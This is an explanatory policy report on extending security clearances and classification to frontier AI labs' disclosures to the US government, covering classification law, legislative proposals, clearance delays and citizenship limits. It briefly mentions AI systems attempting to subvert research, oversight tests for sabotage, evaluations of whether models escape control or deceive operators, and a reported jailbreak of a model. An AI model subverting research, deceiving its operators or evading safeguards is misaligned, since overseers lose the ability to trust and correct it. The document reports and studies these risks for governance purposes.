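# Security Clearances and Classified Handling of Frontier AI Lab Disclosures

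## What labs would disclose and how classification works

Governments use classification to restrict information whose release could damage national security. A security clearance is a finding that a person is eligible to see such information. Some proposals for overseeing frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, would extend this system to the labs' disclosures. A disclosure here means non-public information that a lab gives to a government body, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

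Labs are asked for disclosures because outsiders can see little of their work. A regulator might want to know how much of a lab's AI research is already done by AI systems, since better systems could speed up the research that produces still better ones. Public test scores do not answer this question, as Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself*, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence that Anthropic chose to publish. In January 2025, AI systems wrote only a few percent of the company's approved code; by May 2026, they wrote more than 80%. By August 2026, AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development work while people supervised it only in broad terms, up from 1% in March.

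Chan, Winter and their co-authors, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, find such voluntary reporting patchy. They add that existing mandatory rules either cover internal research use poorly or do not specify which indicators a company must report. They suggest that governments consider requiring much more, such as how a lab splits its research budget between people and computing power, how it decides to expand internal use of a new system, and what incidents its internal systems have caused. A rival lab or a foreign intelligence service would want the same information. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that many of the most informative indicators, such as how many experiments a lab completes and how they fail, are proprietary, and raises the question of how a lab can keep regulators up to date without giving them away.

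### Four kinds of disclosure

A lab might disclose four rough kinds of information: research methods, measurements of its internal use of AI, dangerous capabilities of unreleased models, and security weaknesses that its models have found. A leak would hurt different people in each case.

Research methods are the most familiar kind of secret. If a lab has found a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, a competitor who learns the method gets the same saving without the months of failed experiments. This is a commercial loss, and also a security loss if the competitor serves a hostile state, which could use a software method without building a factory. Nuclear physics has a precedent for how much one result can matter. Quist recounts in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that around 1940, physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that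 graphite would work well inside a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

Only some measurements of internal AI use are as harmless to disclose as they look. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes fourteen measurements of this kind and rates how sensitive each would be for a company to share.

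| Sensitivity | Measurements | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | AI's part in high-stakes decisions; how the lab divides computing power among its activities | Exposes strategy, resources and research productivity |
| Moderate to high | Defects in AI-produced work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research; researchers' headcount and performance; lists of what AI systems may do without approval | Undermines confidence in the company, or exposes research strategy or weak points in security |
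| Moderate | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Shows the structure of spending but no techniques |
| Low to moderate | Comparisons of AI, human and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misbehavior; gains in computing efficiency; researchers' use of time | Depends on how detailed or how flattering the results are |
| Low | Scores on AI research tasks; staff surveys of productivity | Labs tend to publish good scores anyway, and survey answers are subjective |

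Nearly all the reasons that Chan, Padarath and colleagues give against public disclosure are commercial or reputational. The clearest exceptions concern incident reports and permission lists, which could show an attacker where a lab's defenses are weak. As a remedy, they recommend confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

A foreign government would still find these numbers useful. Chan, Winter and colleagues worry that a state whose AI research sped up enough could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might threaten or take preemptive action. A leaked figure showing that an American lab had automated most of its research could feed that fear, though a low figure might calm it. They also suggest that countries develop norms for reporting early-warning indicators. Keeping these numbers secret may therefore not always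 serve the country that does so.

The security interest is plainer when a disclosure concerns the dangerous capabilities of an unreleased model. For example, a test result might show that a model still inside the lab can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Government bodies already take part in such tests. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, and other federal evaluators use classified datasets to test models for chemical and biological risks. Competitors could learn from a leaked result what the next product can do, and an intelligence service could learn which model is worth stealing. CSET considers the most advanced American models vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party. DiMolfetta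 (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a June 2026 presidential memo directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries.

CSET notes that the government might also prefer to keep findings secret so that other countries remain uncertain about what the best models can do, at least while it works out a response. Yet CSET sees strong reasons to publish even fairly sensitive findings, because people outside government cannot respond to capabilities they don't know about and too much secrecy breeds mistrust between countries.

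A case involving security weaknesses came to light in December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at two labs had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography*, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say that they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. A leak would harm the public, since attackers could exploit the flaws before owners replaced their vulnerable systems, but a lab would lose little business because the flaws lie in mathematics that everyone uses.

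Those owners also need a warning, so complete secrecy would defeat the purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI announced that the weaknesses exist and urged a faster move to newer standards. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They also point out that other countries have research labs too. Two companies reached their findings independently, which suggests that others could as well, and that secrecy in such a case allows time for repairs but perhaps does little else.

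### Commercial harm and national security harm

A trade secret is information that has value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. When someone steals or leaks it, the owner loses an advantage and can sue. Classification depends instead on damage to national security, which *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the presidential order that governs most classification, defines as harm to the national defense or foreign relations of the United States. An official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe that damage. The order forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition or to spare an organization embarrassment, and to classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

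A lab's computing budget does not qualify for classification merely because it would be useful to a rival, nor does an incident report merely because its publication would be embarrassing. A cryptographic flaw might qualify easily even if it has no commercial value, provided that the government owns, commissioned or controls the information.

Many disclosures would cause both commercial and national security harm. Executive Order 13526 also lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the items together reveal something new that meets the standard for classification. This complicates reporting industry-wide totals. A total is less commercially sensitive because it hides each company's position from its competitors, but it might show a foreign government how far the American industry as a whole has advanced.

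### Levels of classification and who applies them

Executive Order 13526 sets three classification levels according to the damage that officials could reasonably expect from an unauthorized disclosure: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Officials must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, and must use the lower level if there is significant doubt about which level applies. The order dates from the Obama administration but remains in force. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system, still described it as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026).

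Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and other government officials with written authority can make it, so nobody at a private lab can. The official must record a reason and set a date or event that ends the classification, normally within 25 years.

People at a lab can perform derivative classification, which means marking new material that restates, paraphrases or incorporates information already classified. For example, government scientists might test a model with questions from a classified dataset and share the questions with a cleared engineer at the lab. If the engineer summarizes them in a memo, the memo is also classified, and the engineer has to carry over the markings from the source. No official needs to review the memo first, so one original classification decision can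 lead to many classified documents in a company's files.

### Clearances, companies and rooms

A personnel clearance is an agency's finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement. Even then, the clearance does not entitle them to see any particular document.

Access also requires a need to know, which Executive Order 13526 defines as a determination within the executive branch that someone requires specific classified information to perform or assist in a lawful government function. A government chemist with a Top Secret clearance would not be entitled to read a lab's classified cryptographic findings without one. Quist traces the practice to the civilian scientists who organized American weapons research from 1940 and wanted to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. General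 Leslie Groves then enforced it throughout the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb, where it caused a significant delay at least once. It could also hinder oversight of a lab if the official who reads the incident reports never sees the capability tests that would explain them.

A company needs a facility clearance to do classified contract work. Despite its name, the clearance is a finding that the company itself is eligible. Under the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (NISPOM, 2020), the federal regulation for cleared companies, one of five agencies must make that finding: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Outside this program, agencies can still show classified information to individuals they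 choose.

A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is a room or building that the government has accredited for handling intelligence information. Agencies divide the most sensitive intelligence into compartments and approve readers for each one, so a clearance at the right level does not by itself give someone access. Much classified material does not require a SCIF, and NISPOM allows companies to keep it in approved safes, vaults and closed areas. A company can therefore hold a facility clearance without having a SCIF.

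### Two legal systems

A later president can replace Executive Order 13526. Nuclear information is covered separately by the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and replaced with a new version in 1954. The order does not change the Act's requirements. The Act created Restricted Data, a category of nuclear information that the law itself classifies, whoever produced it, until an official decides to release it. Under the order, by contrast, information is unclassified until an official decides to classify it.

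Either system would give a lab's secrets strong protection from outsiders, since every authorized reader would have passed a government check and anyone who leaked would risk punishment. But the same rules let officials decide who may read classified information, where its holders may keep it and whether anyone may publish it. Labs now make these decisions about their own research. If a lab described a new training method to a regulator and officials lawfully classified it, the lab might need permission to discuss its own invention with its own staff. Anthropic and OpenAI already consult the government about what to reveal of their cryptographic findings, but if those findings were classified, the government would make the final decision. Quist writes that under the Atomic Energy Act, a person could originate Restricted Data and then be unable to possess it lawfully, for lack of a clearance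 or a need to know.

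## Proposals for classified disclosure channels

Many proposals for classified channels between frontier AI labs and the US government are about sending intelligence to the labs. Fewer would have labs send their own secrets to the government, and those contain little detail on how officials should protect what they receive. Other proposals would use secrecy to stop AI research from spreading, a separate goal that sometimes conflicts with disclosure.

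### Sending intelligence to labs

In early 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was collecting suggestions for a national AI plan. In a submission dated March 6, Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to set up classified and unclassified channels for frontier labs and intelligence agencies to share threat intelligence. Agencies would warn labs about hackers and spies, and both sides would report malicious uses of AI models, especially by foreign actors. Anthropic compared these channels to Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies in sectors such as electricity and banking exchange warnings about attacks. It also asked the government to speed up security clearances for industry staff, who would need them to read what came through the classified channel.

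Under this request, labs would report attacks and misuse but would not have to reveal their research methods or how much of their research AI systems do. The request would not compel labs to take part. In a web summary, Anthropic shortened it to "classified communication channels", which could wrongly suggest a general route for disclosures. Elsewhere in the submission, Anthropic supported government testing of powerful models, with access to classified computing, and wrote that developers should have to test their systems if evidence showed critical national security risks. It did not connect that testing to the classified channels or specify how agencies should protect what labs sent through them.

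The Senate Intelligence Committee developed a similar idea in more detail in its draft of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Section 701 would have the National Security Agency (NSA) run a three-year pilot program for sharing intelligence with AI developers that supply an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. The NSA might tell them about signs of a break-in on their networks, or about foreign attempts to copy a model by extracting its capabilities. Only employees with a clearance and a need to know could see classified material, and they could use it only against malicious foreign activity. The NSA would also prepare sanitized versions for wider distribution, for example by putting a summary below a "tear line" in a document.

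S. 4615 would protect the NSA's intelligence through classification and anything a lab sent back through a public-records exemption. Officials would have to withhold the lab's information from anyone who requested it under federal or state law, and the lab would keep its trade secret rights. These provisions do not make the lab's own information classified. The bill was still awaiting a Senate vote when the committee published its *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026) in August.

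### Securing labs like military sites

A warning helps a lab only if the lab can act on it, and in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) doubts that the leading labs could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. Arnold is a political scientist who has written extensively about the harms of government secrecy, but he thinks AI labs need more secrecy. He was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to require labs to disclose their safety evaluations and plans for reducing risks. Arnold considers the proposal a reasonable compromise given the politics of the time, but argues that transparency cannot protect labs from espionage.

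He would regulate models according to their risk. Developers of low-risk models would disclose very little and face no other rules. Intermediate-risk models would require transparency and safety evaluations, but the state would enforce secrecy for sensitive assets such as new algorithms and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. For high-risk models, government auditors would check data centers, and staff would need federal vetting and clearances. A new classification system would treat these models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

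Much of Arnold's evidence comes from an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a company that had unusual access to the industry. According to Arnold, Gladstone found that attackers could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000, that Chinese-made parts create opportunities for sabotage, and that hackers could reconstruct the design of a small AI model from the power consumption of its hardware. These findings make a good case for better physical security and cybersecurity but a weaker one for clearances and classification, since someone who can infer a model's design from its power consumption needs no help from an employee. Arnold also does not explain how a lab with an intermediate model could describe its safety evaluations while keeping its new algorithms secret.

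Other dangerous industries offer a different model, in which the government sets security standards and checks that companies meet them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, examined seven such American systems, including ones in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and included interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It found that these systems depend on a capable overseer, clear security requirements, ways to check compliance, and means of enforcement. Where any of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common.

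Mitch and colleagues at RAND describe four options for AI. In the strictest, Congress would create a new institute in the Commerce Department and require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards that could withstand attacks by foreign states. Labs would submit security plans, incident reports and quarterly risk reports. Inspectors would visit the labs, government testers would try to break into their systems, and the institute could suspend the operations of a lab that failed to comply. The RAND team rates this option highest for security and compliance, but expects it to burden industry the most. In another option, the government would buy AI only from developers that meet its standards. In a third, an industry consortium would certify its own members. The lightest option relies on voluntary cooperation, including shared intelligence and wider access to government programs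 for vetting staff.

Mitch and colleagues do not recommend a single option. They think government-led rules may be warranted if frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, while a more measured view of the risks may justify a lighter approach. None of their options depends on classifying a lab's research. The strictest option would still collect every major lab's security plans and incident reports in one agency, so a single leak could expose them all.

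Congress considered asking for a study of something closer to Arnold's plan. In June 2025, Representative Darin LaHood introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. According to congress.wiki (2025), it would have had the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" for protecting advanced AI from theft. Section 411 of the House intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2026 contained the same idea. The NSA would have had to identify which parts of an AI system would help a rival most, including core insights about training, and any level of security that required substantial government involvement. It would also have had to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment, including staff vetting and clearances.

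Section 411 called only for planning, and it stated that its passage on government involvement did not authorize any regulation. NSA officials would have reviewed industry documents, interviewed experts and visited AI facilities, but labs would have had no duty to hand anything over. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with security clearances, still told its readers to prepare for a surge in demand for cleared AI specialists.

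Congress passed the intelligence authorization in December 2025 as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), but the final text no longer mentions clearances, staff vetting or the hypothetical government project. Section 6601 requires the NSA to develop guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states. The agency may work with companies that volunteer and may share the guidance in classified or unclassified form. Section 1513 may affect labs more because it works through contracts. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) explains that the section orders new security standards for the AI that the Defense Department adopts, and that these will become requirements in the relevant contracts.

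Staff vetting came up again in June 2026, when House members offered amendments to the next defense bill. Representative Ronny Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Defense Department issue nonbinding guidance to its AI contractors on vetting employees, controlling their access and watching for insider threats.

### Sending disclosures to the government

No measure that Congress has enacted gives the government regular information about what happens inside AI labs. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to provide it. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. On request, a developer would have to give the Department of Energy the system's code, training data and weights, along with details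 of its design and training. A developer that refused could not release the system and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. Congress had not enacted the bill by early February 2026.

The department would use this material in a new evaluation program, which would offer classified testing to estimate how likely a system is to escape human control, deceive its operators or help a foreign adversary make weapons. The program would give each developer a formal report. It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalization. Within 360 days of the bill's enactment, the Secretary of Energy would recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

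The bill demands a lot from developers but does little to protect what they hand over. It does not limit who in the department may see the material, exempt it from public-records requests, or restrict its use to testing, although general trade secret law would still apply. Storing a model's weights at a government site would also create a second place from which they could be stolen. Classified testing could protect the department's test questions and results, but it might make the results harder to use, because the engineers best placed to fix a problem might not be allowed to read the formal report if it were classified.

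OpenAI would rather send disclosures to a civilian agency. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, it asks Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. The White House had just put the NSA in charge of evaluating risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Under OpenAI's plan, labs would eventually have to submit their most capable models to CAISI before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Labs would also share measurements of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up AI development.

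OpenAI discusses confidentiality only briefly. Labs would publish safety frameworks and reports, much as some state laws already require, but could redact them to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. CAISI would have access to classified computers for its tests. OpenAI expects CAISI to use the self-improvement measurements when coordinating with national security agencies and foreign partners, but does not specify how CAISI should protect the measurements. It also wants developers to publish the findings of CAISI's evaluations, but proposes no rule for findings reached with classified data on a classified computer, which could be difficult to publish.

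Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology examines the plan line by line in a commentary of the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). She objects that each lab would decide what to redact, under categories broad enough to cover almost anything. OpenAI also proposes a yearly independent audit, but the auditor would check whether a lab follows its own safety framework, not whether its redactions are justified. Khan proposes that labs file a complete version confidentially with a regulator and that someone settle disputes over what the public may see. She also notes that CAISI's staff would need clearances to receive classified data from other agencies, and that those agencies lack workable ways to send it. She thinks these problems may well be harder to solve than gathering the intelligence.

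Any review tied to a model's release leaves out models that a lab keeps to itself. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole" in *Under the Radar*. It points to Executive Order 14409, which in June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of powerful models before their release. According to the institute, labs use their best models internally for months before outsiders learn of them, and in early 2026 these models were about two months ahead of the public ones. Safe Superintelligence has never released a model, so the government cannot see its work. The institute acknowledges that the order provides for talks about models still under development, but says it is unclear whether these would include access or testing.

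The institute offers three remedies. Officials could interpret the voluntary review to include internal models, the president could require top companies to submit them, or companies could report on them periodically, perhaps monthly. The reports might contain test scores, the computing power devoted to internal use, and weaknesses in the models and their infrastructure. They could go to the NSA, the Treasury and CAISI, among others. The institute also wants some agencies to have access to the models themselves, so they can strengthen their defenses before similar hacking abilities spread.

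The argument for requiring labs to disclose internal models is strong, since labs already use these models to speed up their research, but the proposed trigger is hard to apply. A lab would have to disclose a model once it matched or surpassed the company's best on a classified set of tests. Checking this would require either cleared lab staff to run the tests or government testers with access to the model before it was disclosed. The institute also proposes no protection for the reports, even those that list weaknesses.

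### Keeping research from spreading

Some proposals would control research whether or not a lab discloses it. Representative Pat Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), another proposed change to the defense bill, would have the Defense Department plan how to limit the spread of highly advanced AI. The department would define which systems would pose a grave threat if an adversary acquired them, then review the Department of Energy's methods for handling Restricted Data and potentially borrow from them. The amendment also revives the idea of a government AI project by having the department assess the value of developing advanced AI in its own centralized, highly secure program. It would not itself classify any lab's work or require any lab to submit its work.

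The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, goes much further in a draft international treaty. Article VIII designates several kinds of work as Restricted Research, including better methods for creating frontier models, ways to train models on distributed or consumer hardware, AI approaches other than machine learning, and advances in AI chips. An international body would sort this research into Controlled and Banned. Governments would monitor Controlled research and make it available to the body for review. They would have to prevent Banned research and could not help others pursue it by funding, teaching or publishing it.

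MIRI cites the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, and the treaty likewise restricts research by subject, regardless of who does it. But the Act lets cleared people continue secret nuclear research, while the treaty would end Banned research even inside a secure government laboratory. In the treaty, classifying research means labeling it Controlled or Banned, and the article creates no system of clearances or secret documents. The international body could change the definitions as technology advanced, so research that was legal when a lab began it might later become Controlled or Banned.

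### Three aims

People who call for classified channels may want to protect what labs submit, let the government share intelligence with labs, or stop research from spreading. These aims need different rules. Protecting submissions requires restrictions on the officials who receive them, sharing intelligence requires lab staff who can lawfully read it, and stopping research from spreading requires restrictions on the researchers. Several proposals are mainly meant to obtain disclosures, which makes protection more important but does not provide it.

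| Proposal | What would move, and to whom | Protection | Voluntary or mandatory | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 submission | Threat intelligence, both ways between labs and intelligence agencies | Classified and unclassified channels | Voluntary | Share intelligence |
| Fiscal 2027 intelligence bill | Intelligence to labs; threat reports to the government | Classification for intelligence; public-records exemption for labs' reports | Voluntary | Share intelligence and protect submissions |
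| Section 6601 | NSA security guidance to labs | Classified or unclassified versions | Voluntary for labs | Stop spread through theft |
| Strictest option of Mitch and colleagues | Security plans and reports to the Commerce Department | Security standards and inspections at labs | Mandatory | Stop spread through theft |
| Arnold's rules for high-risk models | Models and methods, to cleared people only | New classification system | Mandatory | Stop spread |
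| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Code, weights and training data to the Department of Energy | Classified testing; no clause on submissions | Mandatory | Obtain disclosures |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Models and self-improvement measurements to CAISI | Redacted public reports; classified computers | Mandatory once CAISI is ready | Obtain disclosures |
| America First Policy Institute's options | Internal models, or reports on them, to the NSA and others | None proposed for reports | Either | Obtain disclosures |
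| Harrigan amendment | Nothing from labs | Study of Restricted Data methods | Mandatory for the Defense Department only | Stop spread |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Controlled research to an international body | Ban on publishing Banned research | Mandatory for countries that join | Stop spread |

The fiscal 2027 intelligence bill sets separate rules for sharing intelligence and protecting submissions, which suggests that the two can work together. Efforts to stop research from spreading are harder to combine with disclosure, because a lab that could lose control of a training method by reporting it would have a reason to report as little as possible. It could stay out of a voluntary scheme, and it might answer requests narrowly under a mandatory one.

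MIRI's treaty creates a different conflict because every country that joined would send a representative to the division that reviews Controlled research. If China joined, a Chinese official might be able to examine American labs' work, which is close to the leak that Arnold and the America First Policy Institute most want to prevent. MIRI could reply that such a leak matters much less once countries have stopped racing to build more powerful AI. That is plausible only if the countries can trust one another to stop.

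Sharing classified intelligence can also hinder disclosure. Suppose the NSA warns a lab about a foreign break-in and a cleared employee copies classified details of the warning into the lab's incident report. The uncleared engineers who have to repair the damage could not read that version of the report, and neither could a civilian regulator whose staff lacked clearances.

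## Clearing people, and the effect on hiring

With one narrow exception, only US citizens can get a personnel clearance, and a Top Secret clearance now takes about eight months. Defense contractors have long hired with these limits in mind, but AI labs recruit researchers worldwide and can build and release a new model in less time than a clearance takes.

### From sponsorship to continuous vetting

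People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. An employer has to sponsor them, and may do so only if they need access to classified information for a classified contract. Under NISPOM, a company must keep its requests to a minimum and may not build up a reserve of cleared employees. A lab therefore could not clear its whole safety team in case one member later discovered something that officials wanted to classify. It can sponsor recruits before they start work, but only after they accept a written offer, and the job must begin within 45 days of the clearance.

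The employee then fills in Standard Form 86, a government questionnaire about their background, and provides fingerprints and proof of citizenship. A security officer at the company checks that the answers are complete, but may not share them within the company or use them for anything else. Government investigators search records, by computer where they can, and interview people if necessary. Some agencies also require a polygraph test.

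In the next stage, adjudication, officials compare the results with government-wide guidelines on matters such as debt, drug use and foreign ties. They grant the clearance only if access is clearly consistent with national security. The employee then signs the nondisclosure agreement, which has no end date.

Investigators used to re-examine cleared people every few years. Since the early 2020s, the government has mostly replaced these reviews with continuous vetting, in which automated record checks alert officials to possible problems. About 984,000 people in industry are enrolled, according to ClearanceJobs. Companies must also report adverse information about their cleared employees.

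### Waiting times and backlogs

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts most of the government's background investigations. ClearanceJobs published its latest averages for industry applicants seeking their first clearance.

| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
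| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

For both Secret and Top Secret clearances, officials now take longer to decide a case than investigators take to look into it. Older processing times look shorter partly because DCSA used to leave out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs (2026) reported in March that, with those cases left out, a Top Secret clearance took 227 days and a Secret clearance 156.

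Investigations have become faster. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, shows that the time for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, fell from 157 days to 60, excluding the slowest tenth. But the number of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. Continuous vetting was one cause, as pending cases that began with one of its alerts tripled in a single quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000.

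All such figures deserve some caution. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that much of the data officials reported from 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took. It examined seven agencies' timeliness data for one quarter of 2024 and found that only 14% was accurate and complete.

An eight-month wait for a clearance can outlast the period in which a lab uses a new model only internally. Suppose that a lab sponsored an engineer on the day it began using a model internally and released the model two months later, in line with the America First Policy Institute's estimate. The engineer's Top Secret clearance would arrive about six months after the release. Temporary eligibility, which officials can grant during the investigation if they have found nothing adverse, would shorten the wait. It normally lasts up to a year, and the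 employee has no right to appeal if officials withdraw it.

### Defense Department clearances and the Energy Department's Q and L

The Department of Energy calls its clearances access authorizations. An L requires the same tier of investigation as a Secret clearance, and a Q the same tier as Top Secret. They differ from Defense Department clearances mainly in their treatment of Restricted Data. A Q can cover Restricted Data at every level, while an L covers it only at the Confidential level. Defense contractors can see some Restricted Data with a final Secret clearance, but not with temporary Secret eligibility.

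The kind of clearance a lab employee needed would depend on who received the disclosure. An engineer who helped the Energy Department's nuclear security agency test a model for weapons knowledge might need a Q clearance. A colleague who discussed a foreign break-in with the NSA would more likely need a Top Secret clearance and approval for particular intelligence compartments. The colleague could later move to the nuclear work without a second full investigation, because agencies are supposed to accept one another's investigations if the scope is sufficient. But a clearance from one agency does not guarantee access to another's most sensitive categories of information.

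### Citizens only, with one exception

NISPOM requires companies to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access. The rule applies to green card holders, however long they have lived in the United States.

The exception is the limited access authorization. An agency may grant one in rare cases, if a non-citizen has unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs and no citizen who has or could get a clearance is readily available. A senior official at the agency that awarded the contract must approve it. Many AI researchers could probably meet the test of unusual skills, but the authorization would not let them see much. It does not cover:

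- Top Secret information
- Restricted Data
- intelligence information
- communications security information, such as material on how the government protects its own messages
- anything that officials have not cleared for release to the person's home country
- information that another government supplied in confidence, with a partial exception for NATO material

A British engineer with a Limited Access Authorization could perhaps help with a Secret test of a model's knowledge of chemistry, but could not work on a test of its nuclear knowledge or see an NSA warning drawn from intelligence. A Chinese citizen could expect to see almost nothing, since officials would have to approve the information for release to China. Non-citizens also cannot get temporary eligibility.

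### How many researchers the rule would exclude

Figures on the citizenship of frontier lab researchers are hard to find, so estimates have to start from a broader group. Hu reported in the *South China Morning Post* that an older CSET study found that 59% of computer scientists with doctorates working in the United States were born abroad. Birthplace is an imperfect guide to eligibility, because immigrants who become citizens can get clearances.

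In a lab of 1,000 researchers with the same proportion, 590 would be foreign-born. A citizens-only team would exclude 295 of them if half had become citizens, about 440 if a quarter had, and about 150 if three quarters had. The highest figure may be closer for a frontier lab, since many of its researchers are young and came to the country fairly recently. Even at the lowest figure, the citizenship rule would exclude about one researcher in seven, before anyone failed an investigation or declined to go through one.

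These losses would add to existing recruitment problems. In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that changes to immigration policy could make it harder to recruit and keep highly qualified staff, according to *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The administration has also tried to charge employers $100,000 for certain skilled-worker visas, though court orders were blocking the fee at the time. Researchers from China also have better alternatives than they used to. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that China offered few chances to work at the forefront of AI five or ten years ago, but its companies and universities now train frontier models.

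The case for excluding foreign researchers rests on the risk of espionage. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that many people in Silicon Valley fear Chinese nationals could pass secrets to their government, and calls the fear "not unfounded". Its example, though, is a hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and stole details of its technology. Clearing OpenAI's staff would have done little to stop an outsider. Vetting could help against an employee who meant to steal, but citizenship is a crude way to identify one.

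### The Fable and Mythos order of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government shut foreign researchers out of two frontier models without classifying anything. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public, along with Mythos 5, a related model with stronger cybersecurity abilities. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, reported a possible jailbreak in Fable, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Amazon told Anthropic first, and on June 12 its chief executive discussed it with US officials, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times.

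At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company would need a license to export the models or transfer them within the country, and could face penalties if it did not comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers.

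David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department itself had approved the model for launch only days earlier.

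#### Deemed exports

The order relied on export controls, the rules on which goods and technology American companies may send abroad. Under these rules, if a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the release counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. An American lab can therefore need a license to share controlled technology with one of its own engineers.

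The Commerce Department can impose such a requirement on one company immediately, through a confidential letter called an "is informed" notice. Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on June 16, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis doubtful. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

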